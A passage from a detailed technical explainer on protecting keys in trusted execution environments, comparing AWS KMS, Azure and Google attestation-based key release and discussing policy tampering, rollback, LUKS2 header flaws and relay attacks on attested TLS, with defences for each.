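The "not equals" comparison also succeeds when the request contains no PCR0, so the refusal covers missing attestation documents as well as wrong ones. Encrypt and ReEncrypt requests can never include a document, so the refusal blocks them for everyone, but this does not harm the gateway. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, the manual of a small key-storage project, has a similar refusal but leaves out Encrypt because that project's enclave needs it. The refusal still depends on who may edit the policy, and the account-wide statement could allow many people to do so.

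The flawed policy passes every test of whether the gateway works, so the company has to test refusals too. It should try Decrypt from the parent without an attestation document, from an enclave with one changed byte, and from an administrator's role. KMS's DryRun option reports whether a request would succeed, without carrying it out. Policy changes take time to spread through AWS's systems, so a test run immediately after an edit can reflect the old policy.

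Prowler, a cloud security scanner, automatically checks for this flaw and rates it as high severity. The check requires an attestation condition on every permission for Decrypt and the key-generating operations, but its list of sensitive actions omits ReEncrypt. Operators can also check CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* shows that the log records PCR values only when the request included an attestation document. A successful Decrypt on M with no PCR values in its log entry therefore means that something outside the enclave used the key.

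### How Azure and Google release keys

Microsoft's Azure sends out the master key itself, in a process called secure key release. The customer marks a key as exportable and attaches a release policy to it. When code in a TEE needs the key, it sends its hardware evidence to a verifier, normally Microsoft Azure Attestation, which returns a signed token listing claims about the environment. Azure Key Vault, the key service, checks that the token comes from the issuer named in the policy and that the claims match those the policy requires. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* specifies that the token must also contain an RSA public key whose private half the TEE holds. Key Vault encrypts the released key with that public key, much as AWS KMS does with a data key.

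The conditions a policy can set depend on the hardware. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* gives Intel SGX policies that require a particular program hash, signer or minimum version. Its policies for AMD confidential VMs require genuine hardware, compliance with Azure's rules and, optionally, a specific VM's ID. None of the AMD conditions identifies the customer's program, so a policy copied from those examples would release the key to a compliant VM running any program. For confidential containers, Microsoft's example adds the hash of a policy describing which containers may run, which is closer to a check on PCR0.

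Microsoft's two pages differ on some details. The grammar page says that any verifier can be used if its tokens have the right format and a certificate chain from DigiCert, while the examples page says release works only with claims from Microsoft's own verifier. The grammar page also says that "equals" is the only comparison available so far, yet one example uses "greater" to set a minimum version. A company that plans to rely on another verifier or on the "greater" comparison should test it first.

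A break-in can do more damage when the master key itself is released to the enclave. An intruder who takes over the gateway's enclave on AWS can steal the data keys in its memory and ask KMS for more, but the company can stop further requests by disabling M. On Azure, the intruder could copy the master key and keep decrypting stored data elsewhere. Using a separate exportable key for each customer would limit the loss.

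Google's Confidential Space runs a container on a stripped-down operating system inside a confidential VM. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, the verifier can be Google Cloud Attestation for AMD SEV and Intel TDX machines, or Intel Trust Authority for TDX machines only. As Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes, the verifier issues a token, which the code exchanges for a temporary identity in Google's access system. The owner of the secret sets the conditions for that exchange and permits the identity to use a key in Cloud KMS.

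The conditions for releasing a key can be detailed. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* includes conditions on the container's hash or signature, its start-up arguments, changed environment variables, the operator's account and the hardware type. A condition can also require an Nvidia GPU to have confidential mode fully on, which excludes a developer mode that looks similar from the software side but has its protections disabled.

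Google's standard example, *Create your first Confidential Space environment*, does not use an attested key to encrypt the reply. In the example, two people find out who earns more without revealing their salaries to each other. Their program calls Decrypt with its temporary identity and reads the plaintext from the reply. Secrecy in transit depends on the encrypted connection between the VM and Google, and on the token staying inside the VM. A thief could use a copied token until it expired, so Google limits the danger by making the tokens short-lived. A copied Nitro document, by contrast, does not let a thief read a reply from AWS KMS.

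Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* applies the method to a small image-recognition model. One company owns the model and another runs it on its own pictures. The owner's conditions specify the approved container hash, the operator's account and a supported version of Google's operating system. In the final test, the operator substitutes another container, and Google's access system rejects it. This example controls access to the stored file directly, without a data key.

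The condition that the operating system carry the STABLE label is easy to leave out. An audit by NCC Group (2025) warned that without this condition, code on a debug version of the system might gain access to AWS resources. The container's hash would still match, because the weakness is in the operating system. From 1 April 2027, Google will remove the label from images after about six months, so an operator who does not update will start to lose access.

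| | AWS KMS with a Nitro enclave | Azure secure key release | Google Confidential Space with Cloud KMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evidence | AWS KMS | Microsoft Azure Attestation; Key Vault then checks its token | Google Cloud Attestation or Intel Trust Authority; Google's access system then checks the token |
| Who holds the master key | AWS KMS, always | Key Vault, and after release also the TEE | Cloud KMS, always |
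| What the code receives | A data key, encrypted to its attested public key | The master key, encrypted to its attested public key | Decrypted data, over an encrypted connection |
| What the policy can name | PCR values, role, encryption context | Program hash or signer on SGX; hardware, compliance and VM identity for VMs; container policy hash | Container hash or signature, arguments, operator's account, hardware, GPU mode, system version |

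### A provider's key service or the customer's own broker

A customer can also run a key broker, a program that holds the master key, checks attestation itself and sends data keys to approved code. Google Cloud's documentation describes how a relying party outside its cloud, such as a broker, can request a token with a nonce and a named audience, so that nobody can reuse the token elsewhere, and check it before granting access. On AWS, such a broker could also check the AMD-signed reports that KMS does not accept.

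A broker lets the customer keep the key away from the company that runs the machine. It can also apply rules that KMS cannot, such as requiring a fresh nonce, checking a public log of releases, or waiting for two people to approve a new measurement.

In exchange, the customer takes on the work that KMS does. The broker needs a complete verifier, and the flaw in Evervault's kit shows that even a specialist company can get one wrong. The broker also has to store the master key securely and stay online, since the gateway cannot recover its tokens after a restart while the broker is down. It protects the bakery from the gateway company's staff if the bakery runs it, but not if those staff do.

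Some arrangements divide trust between companies without a broker. Intel Trust Authority can check the evidence for a machine in Google's cloud, so the verifier and the host are different companies, although Google's Cloud KMS still holds the key. Google Cloud also says that a Confidential Space program can present its token to AWS's access system, which lets the program run in Google's cloud while the key stays in AWS. The customer must then set the right conditions in AWS's role settings, where NCC Group found the risk of omitting STABLE.

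KMS is the sensible choice for the gateway, because a broker would add software that the company could get wrong, and the company would still have to trust AWS. A model owner who distrusts the cloud provider has a better reason to run a broker, as long as it runs on machines outside that provider. If the broker runs in a Nitro enclave and gets its master key from KMS, it can add rules about who receives a key, but the owner still has to trust AWS.

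## How a correctly attested system can still lose or misuse its keys

Suppose customers can rebuild the gateway company's image, their software checks attestation documents properly, and the policy on the master key M lets only the reviewed gateway obtain data keys. An administrator can still change that policy later, and an intruder on the parent instance can still feed the enclave wrong or old data. The company can also lose every token at once by deleting a single key.

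### Whoever can change the policy

An administrator with permission for PutKeyPolicy, the operation that replaces a key's policy, can approve a second measurement, start a matching enclave that prints every token, and restore the old policy an hour later. Customers who check the gateway's attestation during that hour will see nothing wrong, because the gateway hasn't changed.

Grants, which are permissions attached to a key separately from its policy, can give the same access. AWS warns that key administrators can create them, and the default administrator permissions in AWS's console include this ability. AWS's *Controlling access to multi-Region keys* explains that each copy of a key in another region has its own policy, which AWS does not synchronise with the original's. If M is a multi-Region key, somebody allowed to replicate it and create keys in the other region can therefore write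 a lax policy for the copy, which contains the same key material and decrypts the same data keys.

As a remedy, Trail of Bits describes adding a policy statement that denies PutKeyPolicy to everyone. AWS normally blocks a policy that locks out its own author, so the company has to switch off that safety check when it submits the statement. The company should also deny the creation of grants and make M a single-region key.

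Customers also need to know that the policy is locked. Trail of Bits suggests publishing the policy and putting its hash in the enclave image. The gateway downloads the current policy from KMS at start-up and requests data keys only if the hash matches. This check works only if the policy is locked, since an administrator could otherwise change the policy after the gateway reads it. It also creates a circular dependency if the policy names PCR0, because PCR0 depends on the image and the image would contain a hash of the policy. The gateway can avoid this by replacing its own measurements in the downloaded policy with a fixed placeholder before hashing it.

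Locking the policy makes updates difficult. A locked policy permanently approves one image, so even a one-line fix needs a new master key with a new policy. The stored tokens then have to be moved to the new key. The old gateway can do this only if its programmers included code to recognise a legitimate successor, whose measurement did not exist when they wrote that code. Asking every customer to submit a new token to the new gateway is simpler, but a company that releases a fix every two weeks would have to ask 26 times a year. If the locked version has a serious flaw, nobody can withdraw its approval, so the company can only disable M altogether.

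AWS Support may be able to undo even a locked key policy, because it can restore access to a key that nobody can manage. A user's answer on the AWS re:Post forum, in *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, says that AWS takes extra steps to prevent people from using this process to bypass security. Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, is less confident, writing that AWS confirms that no administrator can reach the key and then phones the account's contact number, but that a sufficiently powerful administrator in the same account can influence both steps. Wittig recommends restricting who may change the contact details, and thinks that AWS should not be able to reset policies at all. Neither source discusses a key that its owner locked on purpose, though Trail of Bits expects that AWS would not check whether an enclave depends on the key.

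A public record of every policy change would at least let customers notice a reset. Trail of Bits knows of no log of KMS policy changes that an outsider could verify. CloudTrail logs activity on the key, but the log belongs to the company whose administrators the customers are worried about.

For most companies, then, the realistic aim is to make a bad change difficult and visible to colleagues. They can limit PutKeyPolicy to one role that nobody uses day to day, require multi-factor authentication for it, and alert several people whenever the policy changes. A customer who needs more protection can keep M in their own AWS account, as the owner of model weights might, or use a design that splits the key among several services.

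### Wrong data from the parent

Suppose the parent stores these records for two customers, where T₁ and T₂ are their access tokens:

bakery: E(M, D₁), E(D₁, T₁)

brewery: E(M, D₂), E(D₂, T₂)

If an intruder presents the brewery's record as the bakery's, KMS does not decrypt D₂, because the label in the encryption context names the wrong customer.

The label on the data key does not prevent swaps between records encrypted with the same key. Suppose the bakery also stores a token for its bank, encrypted with D₁ like its accounting token. The intruder can swap the two tokens, and KMS will still release D₁ because the label is correct for both. The gateway therefore has to label each record too. It can do this with additional authenticated data, which is text that modern ciphers check on decryption but do not hide. If the gateway encrypts the accounting token with the text "harbour-bakery, accounting",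 decryption fails when it requests the bank token and receives the accounting token instead.

Trail of Bits also describes an attack that it considers unlikely but worth checking for in an audit. Some ciphers lack a property called key commitment, so an attacker can construct one ciphertext that decrypts without error under two different keys. If the attacker could also get their own data keys accepted, they could control what the gateway reads by choosing which key to supply.

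Substituting the master key is more dangerous when the gateway is storing a token than when it is reading one. Suppose the intruder creates a master key N in their own AWS account, with a policy that lets them decrypt anything. When a new customer signs up, the intruder gets the gateway to request its data key from N instead of M. The gateway receives a data key D₃, encrypts the customer's token with it and stores

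E(N, D₃), E(D₃, T₃)

The intruder asks KMS to decrypt D₃ under N and then reads the token. The enclave's attestation is valid throughout, but N's policy allows decryption without attestation.

Having M's full resource name in the measured image prevents this, provided the gateway uses that name both to create data keys and to decrypt them. The part of the ciphertext that identifies the key has no cryptographic protection, so the gateway can't rely on it. Trail of Bits also recommends putting the expected IAM role in the image. The gateway can then query AWS for the role its credentials belong to, and stop if the parent has given it credentials for another account.

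The third problem is that an intruder can reuse an attestation document. KMS accepts a document for five minutes, and nothing in the document ties it to a particular request. Suppose that at 10:00 the gateway requests D₁ over a connection the intruder can read. The intruder copies the document and, before 10:05, attaches it to their own request for D₂ with the brewery's label. KMS approves the request and returns D₂ encrypted to the gateway's public key. The intruder can't read this reply, but they can pass it to the gateway as the answer to its request for D₁, together with the brewery's encrypted token. The encryption context was supposed to prevent this swap, but the swap succeeds because the intruder wrote the label.

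A nonce would not help, because KMS uses neither the nonce nor the user data in the attestation document. According to Rust Digger's copy of AWS's developer guide, an enclave could put the details of its request in the document's user_data field, and a service could then reject the document if it arrived with any other request.

The gateway needs an encrypted connection to KMS that begins inside the enclave, so that the intruder can't copy the attestation document from the request or insert a false reply. The connection also guards against tampering with the reply, which the reply's own encryption mode (AES-CBC) does not detect. An intruder can still see when the gateway contacts KMS and how much data they exchange, which may reveal which customers are active.

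KMS would also accept the attestation documents that the gateway gives to its customers. An intruder with the parent's credentials could send one to KMS and have it encrypt D₁ to the public key that customers use to submit tokens. If the gateway then accepted the reply as a newly submitted token, it might send D₁ to an outside service as if it were a password. The attack would work only if the message formats matched. The company can prevent this by giving customers a non-RSA public key, since KMS encrypts its replies only to RSA keys.

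### Old data that is still valid

When a Nitro enclave shuts down, it loses everything in its memory. Trail of Bits notes that Nitro has no built-in sealing, which some TEEs use to encrypt data so that only the same program can read it later. The gateway company has to build this itself. Encrypting the stored data with a data key under M keeps it secret but does not show whether it is current.

Suppose that on Monday the bakery lets its agent issue invoices of up to €10,000, and on Tuesday it lowers the limit to €500. The gateway encrypts the new rules and stores them on the parent. In a rollback attack, an intruder supplies Monday's file after the next restart. The file decrypts with the right key and label because the gateway wrote it, so the agent can again issue invoices of up to €10,000. The intruder can also force a restart, since the parent can stop the enclave at any time.

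TEEs still do not guarantee that an interrupted program will resume in the state it was in when it stopped. *Chimera* (2026), which describes a system for keeping replicated servers in agreement, calls this property state continuity.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how earlier systems use one. The program hashes each stored object, combines the hashes into one value g, and signs g together with the current counter value c:

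g = H(H(object 1) ‖ H(object 2) ‖ …)

seal = Sign(H(g ‖ c))

Every update increases the counter. When the program reads its data back, it checks the signature, recomputes g and compares the c in the seal with the counter's current value. Monday's file has a valid signature, but its c is lower than the counter, so the program rejects it.

The counter has to be somewhere the attacker can't reset it. Early SGX processors had such a counter, but Intel TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do not. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SGX counters took 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and could wear out within days. Services that keep the counter on other machines add 1 to 76 milliseconds to each change.

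CVM-Store, a storage system for confidential VMs, reduces this overhead by confirming many writes with one counter update. The adjustable delay between updates determines how much an attacker can undo. If every write waits for the counter, a crash can lose at most one write, but with batching it can return the data to the last completed batch. On an AMD SEV-SNP machine, the prototype wrote large objects within about 1% of the drive's raw speed and read them within 1 to 19% of it. Sommer and colleagues include AI models among the intended uses, since an attacker who rolls back a weight file could restore a version with a known backdoor. A loader whose measured code contains the expected hash would also reject the old file.

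For a simpler counter, the bakery's software could store the version number of its latest rules and include it in each signed request, so that the gateway can reject older rules. An ordinary AWS database would be a poor place for the number if the parent's role can write to it, because an intruder on the parent has that role's credentials.

A counter for stored files doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from running two copies of the enclave at once. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats this cloning as a separate problem, since checking software versions does not prevent two instances of the same version from running. If the bakery's limit were €500 a day and each gateway kept its own total in memory, two gateways would together allow €1,000 a day. KMS would give both the data key because both have the approved PCR0.

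### Disks that only appear to be encrypted

Many confidential VMs encrypt their disks with LUKS2, the standard Linux format. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* disclosed that eight confidential computing systems used LUKS2 in a way that let an attacker with write access to the disk read everything the VM stored there. The VM could pass attestation and receive the correct disk key, yet still store its data unencrypted.

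A LUKS2 disk begins with a header containing the volume key, which encrypts the data. The volume key is itself encrypted so that only the right passphrase can unlock it, and the header names the ciphers used for the key and the data. The standard tool, cryptsetup, accepted a "null" cipher, which returns its input unchanged. Because the host controls the disk, it could write a header that named the null cipher for both. Any passphrase would open such a disk, so the VM would unlock it without an error and write its secrets to it unencrypted. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes this mistake in Constellation, one of the eight affected systems, which treated a disk as confidential if it opened with the right key.

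Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes an attack that LUKS2 does handle, in which someone copies a snapshot of the disk and tries to read it. In a confidential VM, the attacker can also change the disk and return it to the VM, which LUKS2 was not designed for. The cryptsetup maintainers told Trail of Bits that LUKS is not meant to detect changes in such a setting, and that they need null ciphers for compatibility with older disks.

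Version 2.8.1 of cryptsetup therefore fixes only part of the problem. It rejects a null cipher for the volume key if the passphrase isn't empty, but still allows one for the data, so an attacker who has seen a header made with the VM's real passphrase can keep the volume key encrypted and change only the data cipher to null.

The VM has to check the header itself. It should first copy the header into protected memory and use only that copy, because otherwise the host could change the header between the check and its use. For the check, Trail of Bits recommends a message authentication code, a short value computed from the header with a secret key, which reveals any change. A VM can instead check that every setting in the header is one it expects, or include the header in its measurements so that a key service can refuse unexpected settings. Of the seven projects that had issued patches by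 30 October, two used an authentication code and five checked the settings. The eighth, Confidential Containers, said that nobody was using the affected code in production. Trail of Bits knew of no attacks that had exploited the flaw, although INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* rates its severity in dstack, one of the seven patched projects, at 8.5 out of 10.

A Nitro enclave has no disk, so it avoids this flaw. Patching the affected systems was not enough, because the unpatched versions still had valid measurements and a host could start one and attack it as before. Trail of Bits therefore told everyone who checks these systems' attestations to reject the old versions.

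### Updating the gateway and withdrawing a bad version

Updating an enclave without interrupting the service requires a period in which KMS accepts both the old and new versions. In Containment Chamber's manual for its own enclave, operators add the new measurement to the policy beside the old one, move the machines to the new image, confirm that they receive their keys, and then remove the old measurement. If the policy also has a statement denying unapproved code, that statement must list both measurements, or it will block the new version. Removing the old measurement is the easiest step to forget, because everything works without it. If a company skips that step for a year, every version released that year can still decrypt customers' tokens.

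Some systems enforce the order of versions automatically. *Intel SGX Enabled Key Manager Service with OpenStack Barbican* (2017) uses a security version number that developers raise when they fix a flaw. An enclave can retrieve a secret only if

version of the retrieving enclave ≥ version of the enclave that stored it

so an old, vulnerable enclave can't fetch secrets that a patched one has stored. A Nitro attestation document has no such number. To withdraw a version, the company deletes its PCR0 from the policy.

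If the policy approves the signing certificate (PCR8) instead, the bad version has no entry of its own to delete. The company can re-sign all its good versions with a new certificate, but it is quicker to add a policy statement that refuses requests with the bad version's PCR0, which overrides the general approval.

Changing the policy affects only future requests to KMS. A flawed gateway that is already running has its data keys in memory and can go on using them, so the company also has to stop those enclaves. An intruder who controls a parent could keep one running, or may have used the flaw to copy the keys already. A safe withdrawal therefore has three parts:

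1. Remove the measurement from the key policy, and from the lists that customers' own verifiers use.
2. Stop every enclave that runs the old version.
3. Replace whatever it could have leaked. For the gateway, this means asking customers to cancel their tokens and issue new ones.

A defence that blocks every return to an older version would also stop a company from going back when a new version crashes. Burke and colleagues built a system called Rebound that allows such a return if a policy authorises it, and records it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Administrators can also mark a version as no longer eligible. The list of eligible versions needs the same protection against rollback as the software, since an attacker could otherwise present an old list that still includes a flawed version. In tests with software deployment on GitLab, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds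 and under 5% to the time taken by complex ones.

### What rotation does and does not repair

Many security rules require companies to replace their keys regularly, but AWS advises against rotating a KMS key unless a regulation or contract requires it. KMS keeps every earlier version of the key material so that it can still decrypt old data, so rotation adds no security. AWS also states that rotating a KMS key does not change the data keys or re-encrypt any data, so it does not help if a data key has leaked.

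To retire M completely, the company has to create a new master key and have the gateway, running in an enclave that both keys' policies approve, re-encrypt each token with a data key from the new master key. The company should then disable M at once, as Containment Chamber advises, because KMS does not allow immediate deletion. Containment Chamber warns that even disabling a key usually takes seconds to spread through AWS's systems and can take minutes. Old backups remain a risk until the change takes effect, since they contain E(M, D) and the data that D decrypts.

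None of this helps against someone who already has both a data key and a copy of the data. Nobody can revoke stolen model weights the way a customer can revoke a stolen access token.

### Losing the key by accident

AWS says that deleting a KMS key is irreversible. Importing the same key material into a new key does not recover the data, because KMS ties each ciphertext to the key that made it. The gateway could recover from losing M by having every customer issue a new token, but a company whose only copy of a model's weights depends on M would lose those weights permanently.

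To guard against mistakes, AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), during which the company can cancel the deletion. Attempts to use the key in that time fail, which can reveal a mistake, but a running gateway already has its data keys in memory and may not contact KMS for weeks. If someone chose a seven-day wait and no enclave restarted that week, the company would see no sign of trouble until M was gone. An alarm for attempts to use the key would not go off either, because there would be no attempts. The company should therefore set an alarm on the deletion request itself, keep the 30-day wait, and restart its gateways more often than every 30 days. It should disable keys it no longer needs instead of deleting them, since it can re-enable them at any time.

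Data can also become unreadable while M is intact. KMS does not store the encrypted data keys, so the company has to back up E(M, D) itself. If it loses the encrypted data key for the bakery, it can no longer read the bakery's token. The token also becomes unreadable if the company has locked the policy to a single image and then loses the image file. A reproducible build serves as a backup for the image, since anyone with the source code and build instructions can make the approved image again.

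A failure of a whole AWS region is harder to prepare for. KMS keeps copies of M in several data centres, but only within one region. Trail of Bits recommends a multi-region key for systems that must survive the loss of a region, but each extra copy has its own policy, and the company has to keep all of them equally strict. The gateway company can reasonably accept an outage instead, because its customers can issue new tokens.

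## Connecting a user to the attested code and not to an impostor

The bakery's software can check every signature and measurement in the gateway's attestation document and still send its access token to an intruder. A valid document shows that a genuine gateway is running somewhere, but the bakery also needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside that gateway.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, normally identifies a server by a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, point out that this establishes trust in the server's network identity but not in its software or hardware. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence about the software and hardware at one end of the connection, but it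 works only if something ties the evidence to that connection.

### Relay and diversion

Suppose the only tie is a nonce. The bakery's software sends a fresh number n and accepts any valid document that contains it. An intruder on the parent instance can then place themselves in the middle:

| Step | Bakery | Intruder | Genuine gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens an encrypted connection and sends n | Answers the connection, opens a second one to the gateway and sends n | Receives n |
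| 2 | Waits | Waits | Returns a signed document containing n |
| 3 | Receives the document and finds nothing wrong | Forwards the document | |
| 4 | Sends its token | Decrypts and copies the token, then passes it on | Receives the token and works normally |

This is a relay attack. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the outcome "endpoint-substitution relay" in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, and note that the intruder keeps forwarding requests so the service behaves correctly.

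The usual defence is to use the attested key pair for the connection itself. The connection opens with a TLS handshake, in which both ends agree on encryption keys. The gateway signs the handshake with the private key that matches the public key in its document, and the bakery's software checks the signature against that public key. An intruder can forward the document but can't produce the signature. The software has to make this check explicitly. Reddy (2026) warned on an IETF mailing list that validating the evidence and the private key independently can allow relay attacks, because both may be genuine but belong to different machines.

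In a diversion attack, the customer connects to the wrong server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft are vulnerable to this attack. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the customer learns which software is running but not whose server it is on. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can silently redirect the connection to a compromised machine. On AWS, an intruder who had copied the gateway's image could start it in their own account, and its attestation document would contain the approved PCR0.

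### A formal test of seven bindings

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined protocols that send evidence during the handshake. It used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The attacker in such a model can read, block and alter every network message but cannot break the encryption without a key.

In the version of the protocol they modelled, TLS 1.3, the client sends a value gᵃ and the server sends gᵇ. Each can then compute the shared secret gᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper can't. With f₁ and f₂ for two ways of deriving a key, the connection then uses

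handshake key = f₁(gᵃᵇ, the first message from each side)

application key = f₂(gᵃᵇ, all messages up to the server's "Finished")

The application key encrypts the bakery's token. The researchers tested whether a piece of evidence e could belong to only one connection:

if the client accepts e with key k, and the server issued e with key k′, then k = k′

In the relay attack, the bakery shares k with the intruder, who shares a different key k′ with the gateway, so the rule fails. The researchers applied the rule at three levels: the shared secret, the handshake key and the application key. A binding that satisfies the rule at one level also satisfies it at the earlier levels.

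| Value included in the evidence | Systems the researchers name | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | | Shared secret |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, and a proof of concept adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium | None |
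| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, since withdrawn | Shared secret |

The researchers' proposed fix binds the evidence to the handshake key, but nothing they tried bound it to the application key. The formula above suggests why. The application key depends on every message up to "Finished", including the one that carries the evidence, so the gateway would have to include in the evidence a value that depends on the evidence itself. The researchers say only that binding to the application key "may not be possible" without additional assumptions.

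In March 2026, the summary quoted in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that no binding reached the first level. By August, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reported that the three bindings that use the early exporter do reach it, but still found that all seven bindings allow relay attacks.

### What the intruder needs

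If the evidence contains only a nonce, as in the researchers' model of Meta's system, an intruder positioned between the client and the server doesn't need to steal any key. They only need a way to get evidence from a genuine enclave for a nonce of their choice.

If the evidence contains the server's public key, the intruder also needs the matching private key. With it, they can sign the handshake and attach the enclave's genuine evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet suggest that the private key might leak through a bug in the code, or that someone else might have it because the operator supplied the key at run time instead of letting the enclave create it.

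CVE-2026-33697 records this flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential VMs. According to CVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), an attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key through physical access to the server, a side channel or an attack on the processor's speculative execution. The attacker could then impersonate the service and read what clients send to it. The description lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, but the machine-readable field excludes 0.8.2, so a scanner that relied on that field would have missed that version. No patch was available when the record appeared in March 2026. The record recommends keeping firmware up to date, checking every available field in the attestation report and, where possible, having both sides use attested TLS with certificates from a certificate authority.

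*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Cocos AI flaw has the same severity score, 7.5 out of 10, as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used TLS library. Heartbleed was easier to exploit. Anyone on the internet could use it against a vulnerable server, while the record for Cocos AI classes the attack as local and highly complex. But Heartbleed let attackers read server memory, including private keys, and a similar bug in an enclave's TLS library could give an intruder the key they need without physical access to the hardware.

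### A broken model and a running service

The ProVerif analysis showed that the modelled protocols allow relay attacks. Whether a real service also allows them depends on how closely the model matches it. The researchers cite Meta's white paper as the source for the binding, so the result could change if Meta's running service makes a further check that the white paper omits. The model also covers only server authentication and excludes handshakes that start from a key the two sides already share.

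In some cases, the evidence goes beyond the model. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems confirmed the flaw in their own products. Sardar also reports that some IETF participants reproduced the results with their own models and built a proof-of-concept attack. The researchers have not released their exploit code, and Sardar states that they took no real data from any real system. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the Cocos AI flaw. Nobody has publicly shown an attacker reading a WhatsApp user's prompt this way.

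Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's service and did not find the relay attack. Sardar's March summary attributes this to the lack of formal analysis in the review, which the reviewers had confirmed. A code review can establish that a program follows its protocol correctly and still miss a flaw in the protocol itself.

### "Attest first" and the leaked key

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna's head of engineering, Van Lare (2026), accepts the findings but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. The hardware still isolates the enclave, and the evidence in a relay attack is genuine. Van Lare recommends verifying each enclave first, giving a secret only to those that pass, and building the private connection from that secret. AWS KMS follows a similar order when it encrypts a data key to the gateway's attested public key.

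Encrypting a token to P, the public key in the attestation document, prevents an intruder who can only forward messages from reading it, even if the TLS connection ends at the intruder's machine.

If the private key matching P has leaked, the intruder can forward the genuine document, receive the encrypted token and decrypt it, and every check the bakery made will still pass. Attesting first and putting the TLS key in the evidence therefore both depend on nobody outside the enclave having the private key. If several enclaves share one secret for months, a single leak lets an intruder impersonate any of them until the company replaces the secret.

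Van Lare also argues that an impostor machine running identical software would never receive the secret "because it could not attest". This is true of a machine without a genuine TEE. But an intruder who runs the approved image on their own genuine hardware can produce valid evidence, and gets the secret unless the check also verifies whose machine it is.

People in the field disagree about how much weight to give the risk of a leaked key. At a March 2026 meeting recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the server's private key, when an attack might expose a different one. Sardar replied that this was the case in which the attack works, and that a fault in how the operator supplies the key could cause such a leak. Both points are fair. An intruder who can read all of the enclave's memory can take the token directly,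 whatever the protocol. But a signing key can also leak by itself, for example into a log file, while the secrets of each connection stay safe. Evidence tied to those secrets would still protect the bakery, but encrypting to P would not if the leaked key was P's private key. A gateway that has to rely on P can limit the damage by creating a new key pair for each session and erasing it afterwards.

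### Vendors' responses and the IETF debate

The researchers first reported the flaw on 7 October 2025. Cocos AI's developers discussed it publicly in February 2026 in *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina. The company published an advisory in March and two more in August, both rated critical at 9.1. The maintainers of the Confidential Computing Consortium's project declared it vulnerable in July, and it was archived five days later. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory on 29 July. In September, Privasys, another vendor, changed two of its libraries to send evidence after the handshake instead of during it. The timeline that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues published that month includes no response from Meta.

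Sending evidence after the handshake avoids the circular dependency, because the application key already exists. Both ends can derive an exporter, a value computed from the connection's own secrets, and the enclave can include it in the evidence:

X = exporter(connection secrets, label)

In a relay attack, the bakery's connection to the intruder and the intruder's connection to the gateway have different values of X. The gateway attests only the value for its own connection, so the bakery's software detects a mismatch and stops. A stolen signing key doesn't help the intruder, because it doesn't change what the genuine gateway puts in its evidence.

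The IETF has a working group on this problem. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that ties fresh evidence to each connection and keeps TLS's ordinary server authentication, which would also address diversion. The protocol must not change TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys.

The two main proposals differ in whether attestation first happens during the TLS handshake or after it. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting during the handshake, with a later stage for repeating the attestation. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that the first stage still allows relay attacks because its binding contains no shared secret, and that it adds complexity but no security beyond what the later stage provides. Sardar, the strongest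 critic of this approach, has a stake in the outcome because he co-wrote the competing proposal. The group's analysis of 5 September covers versions 04 and 06 of the draft, and version 07 came out on 20 September. Eric Rescorla, in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, took no position on the draft's security but objected that it "plainly violates" the charter's rule against modifying TLS.

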